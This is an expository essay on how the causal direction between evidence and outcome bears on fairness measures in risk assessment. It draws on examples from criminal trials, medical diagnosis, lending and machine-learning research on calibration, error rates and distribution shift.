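# Predictive and Diagnostic Evidence in Risk Assessment: How the Direction of Causation Bears on Fairness

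## Evidence that causes an outcome and evidence caused by it

Predictive evidence comes causally before the fact that someone wants to establish and makes it more likely, as age or upbringing may make a crime more likely. Diagnostic evidence is an effect of that fact, such as the footprint a burglar leaves or the fever an infection produces. Courts, doctors and designers of risk-assessment software rely on both kinds, often without separating them. Philosophers and computer scientists use the distinction in debates about fairness because either kind can lead to more mistakes about one social group than about another, but for different reasons.

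Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, compare two defendants. One is on trial for sexual battery, and the victim has testified, but no physical evidence supports the testimony. The prosecution wants the jury to hear that the defendant grew up in a violent household and suffered abuse as a child. The other defendant is charged with burglary. Footprints in the apartment fit a US men's size 10 shoe, and the defendant wears a size 10.

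People with violent childhoods commit sexual violence at a higher rate than the general population. If the childhood contributes to the violence, causation runs from the evidence to the crime. The childhood ended years before the alleged assault and would be the same whether or not the assault took place. With the footprint, causation runs from the crime to the evidence, because the print would not be there without the burglary.

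The outcome, written Y, is the fact at issue, such as guilt of a crime, a disease or a future offense. Predictive evidence causes the outcome (evidence → Y), while the outcome causes diagnostic evidence (Y → evidence). A witness's memory of the burglar is diagnostic because seeing the burglar produced it. Physical diagnostic evidence, such as prints and bullet casings, is also called trace evidence.

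Lawyers had a version of this distinction long before anyone applied it to algorithms. Pundik's *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom* takes it from a 1982 article by the legal scholar R. Uviller, who contrasted the traces of a past event with evidence that "looks forward from an established event or trait". Lee-Stronach's *Just probabilities* (2023) combines a 1980s causal analysis of legal evidence with the formal methods of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect.

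### Three causal structures

Evidence can also point to an outcome without causing it or resulting from it. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) gives the medical example of yellow fingers and lung cancer. Smoking stains the fingers and damages the lungs, so the graph is yellow fingers ← smoking → lung cancer, with no arrow between the fingers and the disease. Statisticians call smoking a common cause, or a confounder. The paper's other examples include age as a predictor of survival (age → survival) and temperature as a sign of pneumonia (pneumonia → temperature).

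In a similar example from Pundik, Coca-Cola drinkers get more skin cancer because people in hot countries drink more cola and get more sun. A correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and they share no common cause. Pundik's example is the near-perfect match between the divorce rate in Maine and margarine consumption in the United States. That match gives no reason to expect the two to move together in a year nobody has examined.

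Uviller's wording is loose enough to count yellow fingers as predictive, since a doctor can look forward from the stain to the disease. In the stricter causal sense they are neither predictive nor diagnostic, because they neither cause the disease nor result from it. This hardly matters for forecasting the disease, but it matters for preventing it, because cleaning the fingers doesn't reduce the risk.

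The order in which people discover facts does not show which caused which. A doctor reads the thermometer before diagnosing pneumonia, though the pneumonia caused the fever. A defendant's childhood is predictive evidence even if the jury hears about it on the last day of the trial. A footprint is diagnostic only if the crime produced it. Di Bello and colleagues note that prints and casings can already be at a scene before the crime occurs. A print that a plumber left the day before is not an effect of the burglary, however well it matches a suspect's shoe. If the burglary did produce the print, it also produced the match between the print and the defendant's shoe, though it did not cause the defendant to wear a size 10.

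The same trait can therefore be evidence in two ways. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi 2026) uses the trait "young man" as an example. Suppose an eyewitness saw a young man at the scene, and the defendant is a young man. This is match evidence, meaning that a trait of the defendant matches a trait of the perpetrator that someone found at the scene or described. Suppose instead that there was no eyewitness, but statistics show that young men commit this type of crime more often than older men. The defendant's age and sex are then profile evidence, meaning evidence of a stable trait that is more common among people who commit such crimes. The trait is linked to guilt in the first case by the witness's memory, which the crime caused, and in the second by whatever makes young men more prone to such crimes.

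In an illustration from *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions* (Di Bello and O'Neil, 2020), 20 percent of men who fit a profile (unemployed, drug-addicted and from a broken home) go on to commit serious violence, compared with 0.1 percent of the general population.

Not all predictive evidence is profile evidence, however. A documented quarrel with the victim is predictive because it is a motive, which comes before the crime and makes it more likely, but it also concerns this victim and this crime. Evidence connected in this way to the time and place of one crime is case-specific, whether it is a cause or an effect of the crime. Diagnostic evidence that is not case-specific is harder to think of, and the 2026 paper gives this as the reason people tend to confuse the two distinctions.

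A prior criminal record is harder to classify than any of these. It is diagnostic of the old offense, at least if the conviction was correct, because that offense produced the record. It cannot be diagnostic of a new offense, since it existed first, but it need not be a cause of the new offense either. A lasting disposition or lasting hardship could have led to both offenses, just as smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer. Police also record more offenses where they patrol heavily, so a long record may partly reflect where a person lives. If the "new offense" in the data is really a new arrest, the same patrols make that arrest more likely too.

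In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) name continuing social pressures and discriminatory policing as possible reasons why past records predict future crime, but they do not estimate how much each contributes. Di Bello and O'Neil cite a figure that someone with a burglary conviction is 125 times more likely to commit burglary than a member of the general population. Any mixture of social pressures and discriminatory policing could produce such a figure.

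### Error rates, calibration and the likelihood ratio

Arguments about fairness usually start from a protected characteristic A, a group trait such as race or sex that should not affect how others judge a person. They then compare how well a method of judgment works for the groups that A defines. In an invented example, a clinic sees 100 patients from each of two groups, and a nurse flags everyone with a fever as a likely case of pneumonia.

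| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with pneumonia | 50 | 20 |
| Patients with pneumonia and a fever | 40 | 16 |
| Patients with a fever but no pneumonia | 5 | 8 |

The base rate is the share of a group with the outcome, here 50 percent in Group 1 and 20 percent in Group 2. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged. The nurse flags 5 of 50 healthy patients in Group 1 and 8 of 80 in Group 2, so the rate is 10 percent in both. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who are missed. She misses 10 of 50 sick patients in Group 1 and 4 of 20 in Group 2, so the rate is 20 percent in both. Medical writers more often report sensitivity, which is the complement of the false negative rate (80 percent here), and specificity, which is the complement of the false positive rate (90 percent).

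The nurse's method satisfies equal error rates (also called equalized odds or classification parity), the requirement that both error rates be the same across groups.

Calibration concerns the reverse question of how often a person with a given score or flag has the condition. To check it, van Amsterdam explains, one collects all the cases to which a model assigns a probability of, say, 10 percent and sees whether 10 percent of them turn out positive. Calibration across groups requires the same score or classification to mean the same probability in every group. The nurse's flags are not calibrated in this sense, because 40 of the 45 flagged patients in Group 1 have pneumonia (89 percent), compared with 16 of 24 in Group 2 (67 percent). The fever check flags the same share of sick patients in both groups, and the same share of healthy ones, but pneumonia is rarer in Group 2, so a larger share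 of the flags there are false alarms.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a single piece of evidence. In a criminal case it is the probability of the evidence if the person is guilty, divided by its probability if the person is innocent. For the fever, with disease in place of guilt, it is 80 percent divided by 10 percent, or 8. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

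odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

A patient from Group 1 starts at odds of 1 to 1 and moves to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. A patient from Group 2 starts at 1 to 4 and moves to 8 to 4, or 67 percent. These are the same percentages as before. Evidence of a fixed strength can therefore lead to different conclusions about people from groups with different base rates.

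English judges met this reasoning in a real footprint case, R v T, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2010. According to *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011), T had been convicted of murder partly because marks at the scene resembled the soles of T's size 11 Nike trainers. The prosecution's expert assumed that T's shoes were certain to match the sole pattern if they had made the marks. About 20 percent of the shoes that passed through the forensic laboratory had that pattern, so the chance of a match with someone else's shoe was 0.2, and the likelihood ratio was 1/0.2, or 5. About half of such shoes would show similar wear, giving a second ratio of 1/0.5, or 2. With size and damage included, the combined ratio was roughly 100.

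A ratio of 100 multiplies the odds that T's shoes made the marks by 100. If the odds were 1 to 1,000 before anyone looked at the shoes, they would now be 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent, rather than 100 to 1. Even proof that T's shoes made the marks would not establish guilt, since a person can leave marks at a scene without committing the murder.

The ratio also depends on which shoes the expert counts. Under cross-examination, the expert said that Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with this sole over roughly a decade, while shops in the United Kingdom had sold some 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. The periods differ, but on those figures well under 1 percent of sports shoes had the pattern, and the ratio for the pattern alone would be in the hundreds. The court allowed T's appeal and ruled that data on footwear were too unreliable for such calculations.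 Redmayne and colleagues accept the complaint about hidden and inconsistent figures but reject the wider ban, because writing out each ratio requires an expert to consider the defense's explanation and lets a second expert check the work.

The same arithmetic applies to predictive evidence. In a burglary example from a 2026 paper by Di Bello and colleagues, prior offenders commit 80 percent of the burglaries in an area and make up about 1 percent of its population, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 80. Learning of a suspect's record would then raise a 50 percent probability of guilt to about 99 percent. The paper disputes this calculation because the 80 percent describes burglaries in general, and the jury has to decide about one. But the likelihood ratio itself does not show the direction of causation, so it cannot distinguish a criminal record from a footprint. Showing the direction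 requires a causal graph.

### Chains and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Such graphs usually satisfy the Markov condition, which means that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its direct and indirect effects can give further information about it.

The clinic illustrates the rule. Suppose that people in Group 1 get pneumonia more often because of where they live, and that the disease affects body temperature in the same way in everyone. The graph is then a chain, group → pneumonia → fever. If we don't know who has pneumonia, group membership helps predict fever, since 45 of 100 patients in Group 1 have a fever and only 24 of 100 in Group 2. Once we know whether a patient has pneumonia, group membership no longer helps, because in both groups 80 percent of patients with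 pneumonia have a fever and 10 percent of healthy patients do.

The effect depends on there being no other route. If one group took more fever-reducing medicine, group membership would still affect who had a fever among the sick. In *Classification Parity, Causal Equal Protection and Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi point out that predictive evidence typically creates a route that bypasses the outcome, such as group → upbringing → verdict. Holding guilt or innocence constant doesn't block this route, because guilt does not lie on it.

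Observing a variable and intervening on it can give different answers. Observing means selecting the cases in which the variable already has a certain value. Intervening, written do(...), means setting the variable to that value from outside, which removes the arrows into it and leaves the rest of the causal graph unchanged.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 smoke. Half the smokers have yellow fingers, and nobody else does. Lung cancer develops in 10 percent of smokers and 1 percent of everyone else. Everyone with yellow fingers smokes, and the cancer rate among them, written P(cancer | yellow), is 10 percent. If all 1,000 people had their fingers painted yellow, finger color would no longer depend on smoking, so it would not show who smokes. The cancer rate among people with yellow fingers, now written P(cancer | do(yellow)), would then be the rate for the whole group, 28 in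 1,000, or 2.8 percent.

Observing a variable also differs from setting it by intervention when the variable is the outcome itself. If violent upbringings make crime more likely, then learning that a person is innocent makes it slightly less likely that they had a violent upbringing. Setting innocence by intervention, written do(Y = 0), leaves that probability unchanged because it cuts the arrow from upbringing to crime. No court can carry out this intervention on a past crime. It is a calculation on the graph, and its result depends on whether the arrows are correct.

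### Looking back and looking forward

A criminal trial concerns a past event. If the crime happened, it had time to leave effects, and investigators can look for prints, stolen goods or people who saw something. The prosecution can add predictive evidence, such as a motive, so a trial may draw on both causes and effects of the same act.

A risk assessment concerns an event that has not happened and may never happen. Before a trial, for instance, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant, require bail or order detention may consider criminal history, age, employment and drug use. American courts also use software tools such as COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, which estimate the risk of reoffending from inputs of this sort. Because a future event cannot have caused present evidence, the evidence for a forecast must either contribute to the outcome or share a cause with it. A defendant's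 announcement of a plan to flee is probably of the second kind, since the intention to flee leads to both the announcement and the flight.

Similarly, doctors usually diagnose a present disease by reasoning back from symptoms, and usually make a prognosis by reasoning forward from a patient's present condition to a later event. In policing, Loi and colleagues compare software that sends patrols to districts with high past crime rates and a system that scans camera footage after someone has reported a violent crime. Both may send officers to the same streets, but the first uses predictive evidence and the second uses diagnostic evidence.

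The outcome usually differs as well. At trial, Y is the claim that the defendant committed a particular crime at a stated time and place. In a pretrial assessment, as Di Bello and colleagues observe in the 2026 paper, the judge asks about the chance of any future offense, and a trait that provides little evidence about who broke into one apartment on one night may still help predict future offending.

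## How causal direction decides which disparities signal bias

A test or forecast that applies the same rule to two groups can still produce different statistics for them. Some differences come from the makeup of the groups, while others suggest that the evidence works differently in each group. The direction of causation helps distinguish these two kinds of difference.

Let X be the evidence and Y the outcome. Error rates depend on P(X | Y), the probability of the evidence given the outcome, and calibration depends on P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the evidence. If the outcome causes the evidence, P(X | Y) describes the causal process, which may be the same in every group. If the evidence causes the outcome, P(Y | X) describes that process.

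### When the outcome causes the evidence

Suppose a blood test responds to a protein that an infection produces. The infection rate is 10 percent in Group 1 and 30 percent in Group 2, perhaps because of where the members of each group live. The infection produces the protein in the same way in everyone, and in both groups the test is positive for 90 percent of infected people and 5 percent of uninfected people.

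| Per 1,000 people tested | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 100 | 300 |
| Infected, with a positive result | 90 | 270 |
| Uninfected, with a positive result | 45 | 35 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 67% | 89% |

The error rates are equal because only the infection affects the result. As with the nurse's fever check, a positive result is right less often where the disease is rarer, here in Group 1. If a vaccine cut Group 2's infection rate to 10 percent, the same test's positive results there would also be right 67 percent of the time. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that equal error rates stay equal when base rates change in this way. Demographic parity, the requirement that a tool flag the same share of each group, may not hold after such a change. Here the test flags 13.5 percent of Group 1 and 30.5 percent of Group 2.

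The difference in what a positive result means can still hurt people. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures such a difference as the gap between the groups' true outcome rates at the same score. Here, that gap is 22 percentage points for a positive result. If a doctor treated everyone who tested positive, a third of the patients treated in Group 1 would not need the treatment. But the doctor can correct for this by taking each group's base rate into account, and the gap is not evidence that the test works badly for Group 1.

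A gap in the error rates would be more suspicious. If the test found 90 percent of infections in Group 2 but only 70 percent in Group 1, something other than infection would have to be affecting the results. For example, the clinics that serve Group 1 might be storing blood samples badly.

### When the evidence causes the outcome

Suppose now that a lender wants to predict which borrowers will default, and that losing a job makes default more likely. In both groups, 60 percent of borrowers who lose their jobs default, compared with 10 percent of those who keep them. Many members of Group 2 work in a declining industry, so 60 percent of the group lose their jobs, compared with 20 percent of Group 1. The lender flags everyone who has lost a job.

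| Per 1,000 borrowers | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost job and defaulted | 120 | 360 |
| Lost job but repaid | 80 | 240 |
| Kept job but defaulted | 80 | 40 |
| Kept job and repaid | 720 | 360 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 10% |

In both groups, flagged borrowers have a 60 percent chance of default and unflagged borrowers have a 10 percent chance, so the flags are calibrated. But a borrower who will repay is four times as likely to be flagged in Group 2 as in Group 1. The error rates differ because, among borrowers who will repay, more have lost their jobs in Group 2.

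False positive rates can differ between groups even when the base rates are equal. Di Bello and colleagues give a numerical version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which each person has a known chance of committing a crime. One room holds ten people with a 90 percent chance and ten with a 10 percent chance. Another holds ten people at 60 percent and ten at 40 percent. On average, each room will contain ten offenders and ten innocent people. A rule that convicts everyone above 50 percent will, on average, wrongly convict one innocent person in the first room and four in the second. The scores are perfectly accurate in both rooms, and the rates differ because the risks in the second room lie closer to the threshold.

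Calibrated scores can also lead to yes-or-no classifications that are not calibrated, as in the two rooms. A score of 60 percent means a 60 percent chance of guilt wherever it occurs, but "above 50 percent" means a 90 percent chance in one room and a 60 percent chance in the other. This problem doesn't arise with the lender's flags, but only because they divide borrowers by a single yes-or-no fact.

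Di Bello and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Beigang. A court treats youth as evidence of violent crime. In one county Christians tend to be younger than Muslims, and in another they tend to be older. Other things being equal, the false conviction rate will be higher for Christians in the first county and for Muslims in the second. If an error-rate gap proved religious bias, the same rule would be biased against both religions.

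For the lender, a calibration gap would be the more suspicious finding. If 40 percent of people in Group 2 who lost their jobs defaulted, compared with 60 percent in Group 1, treating every job loss alike would overstate the risk for Group 2. Its members might have savings or family support that the lender had not recorded.

### The impossibility theorem

The lender could not have adjusted its flags to be both calibrated and equal in error rates while the base rates differed and the predictions were imperfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved versions of this result during the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending.

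Chouldechova's version follows from counting. Let p be a group's base rate, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who have the outcome. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

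FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless there are no false positives. The lender's PPV is 60 percent, so there are two wrong flags for every three right ones. That means 80 wrong flags among the 800 borrowers who repay in Group 1, and 240 among the 600 who repay in Group 2.

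Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for probability scores. They require the scores to be calibrated in each group and the average score among people with the outcome to be the same in both groups, and likewise among people without it. A method can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. If the lender assigned scores of 60 and 10 percent instead of flags, borrowers who repay would have an average score of 15 percent in Group 1 and 30 percent in Group 2. They also prove that a method can nearly meet the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

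Equal base rates make it possible to meet the fairness conditions but do not guarantee it, as Hedden's rooms example shows. The simplest way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, but that is useless for telling people apart.

The theorem applies to both directions of causation and does not favor either measure. But when the causal process is the same in every group, its direction determines which measure holds and which fails. Equal error rates hold for the blood test but fail for the lender, where calibration holds instead. The expected failure shows only that the groups differ in their base rates or in the distribution of the evidence. If the measure that should hold fails, either the causal process differs between groups or the tool leaves out or distorts something relevant.

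*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) avoids the conflict in another way, by positing an ideal world in which the groups have equal base rates. This requires the normative assumption that differences in base rates come entirely from past discrimination and biased data collection. Even if that assumption were right, doctors would still have to treat the infections their patients actually have.

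### Origins in machine learning

The statistical idea comes from research on why a program trained on one set of data may fail on another. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call predicting an effect from its cause causal prediction, and predicting a cause from its effect anticausal prediction. Reading handwriting is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image from which a program must recover the digit.

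Schölkopf and colleagues' main assumption is that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect is independent of how common the cause is. One of their examples is gene splicing, a step in processing genetic information. Its basic mechanism may be the same in several species even though their genetic sequences differ. Under this assumption, P(Y | X) should stay the same in causal prediction when the mix of inputs changes. When outcomes become more or less common in anticausal prediction, P(X | Y) should stay the same. The new P(Y | X) can then be calculated with Bayes' theorem. They credit a 2009 work by Storkey with describing both cases earlier.

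They also predicted when unlabeled examples, meaning inputs without known answers, would improve a model's predictions. If the inputs are causes, unlabeled examples shouldn't help, because the distribution of the inputs carries no information about the mechanism, but they can help if the inputs are effects. A re-examination of results from three earlier studies supported this. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), which looks back on the work, reports that many classifiers turned out to be using effects to predict a cause.

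Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a program may need retraining even if P(Y | X) is the same everywhere, because a simple rule can fit well where the training data are plentiful and badly elsewhere. A lender with few past borrowers from Group 2 could run into this problem. The independence assumption is easier to accept for gene splicing than for human institutions. A bank that sees many defaults in one neighborhood may become stricter there, which may cause more defaults.

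### Tests on medical models

Van Amsterdam applies the idea to case-mix, the mix of patients a clinic sees. A specialist hospital, for instance, sees more high-risk heart patients than a family doctor does. He compares calibration with discrimination, which here means how well a model separates people with the outcome from people without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

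Van Amsterdam proves that a model that gives the correct probability for every kind of patient remains calibrated when the mix of patients changes, as long as the new clinic has no kinds of patients that were missing from the old one. Van Amsterdam also proves that if the frequency of the outcome changes while P(X | Y) stays the same, then the AUC and the sensitivity and specificity at every threshold stay the same. The calibration theorem doesn't cover a model that underestimates risk in older patients, which will look worse in a clinic that has more of them.

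He trained and tested models in three simulated settings: a screening program, a family practice and a hospital. For the diagnostic models, the disease rate was 20 percent, one third and 50 percent respectively. Discrimination stayed the same across settings, but calibration changed. The prognostic models showed the reverse. The average risk was one third in both the practice and the hospital, but individual risks were closer together in the hospital, which makes patients harder to separate.

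Van Amsterdam tested the theory on real models using a published review of predictions about heart disease. The review had usable data on 1,170 validations, in which researchers had tested 342 models on new patients. For each validation, van Amsterdam calculated the relative change in how far the AUC exceeded 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 is a change of −20 percent. As the theory predicts, these changes varied more for prognostic models. Their variance was about 8.2 times as large as for diagnostic models, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.41 to 15.10. Because variance is measured in squared units, this means the typical change was nearly three times as large.

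Only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models, of which there were 11. Van Amsterdam classed every diagnostic model as anticausal and every prognostic model as causal, which he concedes may be too crude. The review had no quantitative data on calibration, so he could not test the prediction that prognostic models stay calibrated.

*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) provides some evidence against that prediction. Its models forecast outcomes for patients whose colorectal cancer had spread to the liver. Calibration worsened between patient groups when the recorded risk factors were distributed differently, and also when their relationship to the outcome differed. The paper suggests differences in standards of care and unrecorded risk factors as reasons. The theorem still holds, because it assumes a perfectly calibrated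 model and the same P(Y | X) everywhere, but the two findings together suggest that real forecasts often fail to meet those conditions.

Different causes can also shift the data in ways that look alike statistically, so *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) recommends using causal graphs to choose predictors separately for each medical problem.

### From hospitals to social groups

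The same theory of reliability applies to fairness if we compare social groups instead of hospitals. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) works out what happens when groups differ in various ways. If evidence causes the outcome, the groups may differ in how common the evidence is, as with the lender, or in how the evidence leads to the outcome. If the outcome causes the evidence, they may differ in how common the outcome is, as with the blood test, or in how the outcome produces the evidence. The measure expected to stay equal across groups does so only when the process linking evidence and outcome is the same in each group.

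Calibration in the predictive case is harder to guarantee than equal error rates in the diagnostic case. Any rule, however poor, that uses only the blood test result will have equal error rates, because the results have the same distribution in both groups among infected people and among uninfected people. But calibration requires a model that estimates the probabilities correctly. A score that lumps together people with different risks can be miscalibrated even if P(Y | X) is the same in both groups.

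Pfohl and colleagues also show that a model that uses a person's group fully and correctly is calibrated whichever way causation runs. For the blood test, such a model would assign a positive result a 67 percent probability of infection in Group 1 and 89 percent in Group 2. But using these probabilities to make decisions can make the error rates unequal. If a hospital admitted only patients whose probability exceeded 80 percent, it would admit 90 percent of infected people from Group 2 and none from Group 1. The designers of a diagnostic tool therefore have to choose between interpreting the evidence the same way for both groups and giving each person an accurate probability.

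Diagnostic evidence is harder to interpret when group membership also affects it. *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) studies chest X-rays, which show signs of both pneumonia and a patient's sex. If most of the pneumonia patients in the training data are women, a program can improve its score by treating signs that a patient is female as signs of pneumonia. This shortcut will fail in a hospital where the correlation between sex and pneumonia is different.

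Makar and D'Amour assume that sex and pneumonia are correlated but that neither causes the other, and that the effects of pneumonia can be separated from the other features of the image. They show that if a program's scores have the same distribution for sick women as for sick men, and the same distribution for healthy women as for healthy men, its average loss (a measure of prediction error) stays the same when the correlation changes, as long as the overall pneumonia rate is fixed. The overall loss is a weighted average of the losses for these four groups. If the losses for sick women and sick men are equal, changing the ratio of women to men among the sick does not affect the overall loss, and the same holds among the healthy. The best program with this stability also has equal error rates for women and men, so under these assumptions fairness in this sense does not conflict with reliable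 performance.

To test this, they used 21,232 X-ray studies from a public collection and arranged the training data so that 90 percent of pneumonia patients were women and 90 percent of healthy patients were men. An ordinary neural network did best on data with a similar correlation, but its performance fell quickly when they weakened or reversed that correlation. A program trained on data reweighted to make sex and pneumonia unrelated was more stable and had smaller gaps in error rates between men and women. It also did better than a program trained directly to equalize the two groups among the sick and among the healthy, because that method had to compare them within very small batches of images. The extreme correlation was artificial, so the experiment does not show how common such shortcuts are in hospitals.

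The assumptions also fail in some ordinary cases. Makar and D'Amour give the example of electrocardiograms, in which heart conditions look very different in children and adults. Unequal error rates could reflect a biological difference that the program has failed to learn.

### How the data were collected

The way people enter a data set can create a correlation between group and outcome, so the direction of causation between evidence and outcome does not alone determine which disparities signal bias. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask which group statistic would reveal whether a tool satisfies counterfactual fairness, the requirement that it would have classified a person the same way had their protected characteristic been different. They find a different statistic for each of three sources of bias.

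With measurement error, the recorded outcome is wrong more often for one group. Police might record a larger share of the crimes that members of one race commit, even though the true crime rates are equal. A counterfactually fair tool will then satisfy demographic parity, flagging the same share of each race.

With selection on the outcome, both the outcome and the group affect who enters the data. For instance, people with a disease and richer people may both be more likely to have laboratory tests, so wealth and disease become correlated among the people tested. Once disease status is known, wealth gives no further information about the evidence the tool uses, so a counterfactually fair tool has equal error rates across wealth groups.

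With selection on the predictors, both the evidence and the group affect who enters the data. A bank may have records only for people who chose to become its customers, and their finances and group may both have influenced that choice. Once the finances are known, the group adds no information about repayment, so a counterfactually fair tool is calibrated.

Anthis and Veitch checked these results on a standard income data set. They added an artificial protected characteristic, created each kind of bias, and trained a counterfactually fair tool on each version. The table gives the size, but not the direction, of the resulting gaps between the groups in percentage points.

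| Source of bias | Gap in share flagged | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.1 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection on the outcome | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on the predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each case, only the predicted gap nearly disappeared. With measurement error, the fair tool was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0 against 82.8 percent) but more accurate on the unbiased data (82.0 against 80.3 percent). Because Anthis and Veitch created the biases themselves, the experiment confirms the mathematics but cannot show which bias is present in a real data set.

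The results also depend on strong assumptions. One is faithfulness, which means that causal effects do not happen to cancel out exactly. Another is that the association between group and outcome is "purely spurious", so that changing a person's group would not change the outcome. This second assumption excludes many important cases. If discrimination makes people poor and poverty makes them more likely to default, then group does affect the outcome, and fairness need not correspond to a single statistic as it does in these results.

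### Mixed evidence, severity and unfair outcomes

Many real tools use both causes and effects of the outcome as inputs. A diagnostic model may use age, which can contribute to a disease, and fever, which the disease causes. Van Amsterdam suggests that developers who need stable performance should avoid mixing the two where they can.

An assessment that mixes predictive and diagnostic evidence can be calibrated and still have different false positive rates across groups. Suppose, combining the numbers from the lender and the blood test, that a trait raises the chance of a disease from 10 to 60 percent, that 20 percent of Group 1 and 60 percent of Group 2 have the trait, and that the groups differ in no other relevant way. A test is positive for 90 percent of sick people and 5 percent of healthy people. Someone with both the trait and a positive test has a 96 percent chance of being sick in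 either group. If a doctor flags only these people, the flags are calibrated, but the false positive rate is 0.5 percent in Group 1 and 2 percent in Group 2. The test alone would have the same false positive rate in both groups, but adding the trait makes the rates differ, as they do in a forecast. If group membership also affected the disease through some unrecorded factor, calibration could fail as well.

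Even a purely diagnostic test may have unequal error rates without being biased, because sensitivity often depends on how severe the disease is. Suppose that 95 percent of severe cases and 60 percent of mild cases cause a fever. A fever check will find 88 percent of cases in a group where four fifths are severe, but only 67 percent in a group where one fifth are. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect, and van Amsterdam notes that reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity change with how common the disease is. In this example, comparing cases of equal severity would remove the gap. Pfohl and colleagues similarly recommend reweighting the data to compare groups with similar characteristics.

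A more basic objection is that the expected statistics can hold even when the process is unfair. Di Bello and colleagues describe a jury that is biased against Black defendants and prosecutors who bring weaker cases against them. Suppose, for example, that half of the innocent Black defendants face weak evidence and the jury convicts 10 percent of them, while the other half face strong evidence and the jury convicts 30 percent. All innocent white defendants face strong evidence, and the jury convicts 20 percent. The false conviction rate is 20 percent for both races, although innocent defendants facing strong evidence are more likely to be convicted if they are Black.

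The outcome may also be the product of injustice. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) gives the example of employers who discriminate by race when hiring. Having a job raises a person's income, so an analyst could use income to infer who has a job. The error rates may be equal across races, but the inferences will reproduce the effects of the discrimination. Similarly, if racial bias lowers people's incomes and incomes determine their credit limits, a forecast of credit limits based on income can be calibrated and still reproduce the effects of that bias.

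Traag and Waltman also describe a case in which error rates differ without any injustice. Race and religiosity both affect how often people attend church, and someone uses attendance to infer religiosity. The error rates will differ by race, but on their account the inference is unfair only if it carries forward an unjustified causal effect, and this case has none. The gap is still useful because it shows that the same attendance record is not equally good evidence of religiosity in every group.

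Whether such an inference is acceptable depends partly on its use. A statistician estimating unemployment needs to know who has a job, even if the hiring was unfair. But a landlord who uses the same method to reject people it classes as jobless adds to their disadvantage. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) ties the choice of fairness standard to which causal paths from a protected characteristic to a prediction society accepts. If society accepts none of the paths, the appropriate standard is demographic parity. If it accepts all of them, the standard is calibration, and if it accepts only some, the standard falls in between. Plečko and Bareinboim say that the choice of paths usually depends on social consensus and legal requirements.

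## Why courts distrust profiles as evidence of guilt

Criminal courts often exclude evidence about what kind of person a defendant is, even when it is accurate. In the fall of 1992, officers arrested two brothers, Neng and Lee Vue, as they left a rented apartment in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. A package from Thailand addressed to "Tom Brown" had just arrived there, containing baskets with raw opium woven into them. Lee Vue had carried the package into the building, but nobody had opened it. The brothers were Hmong immigrants from Laos who lived in the Twin Cities area of Minnesota. They said they had rented the apartment for a third brother and two of his friends, and knew nothing about the opium.

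In *United States of America v. Neng Vue* (1994), federal appeals judges in the Eighth Circuit reversed the convictions of two brothers, although they thought the evidence was sufficient to support them. At the trial, a customs supervisor had estimated that 95 percent of the opium smuggling cases in the area involved Hmong people. This testimony violated the brothers' rights to due process and equal protection by inviting the jury to "put the Vues' racial and cultural background into the balance".

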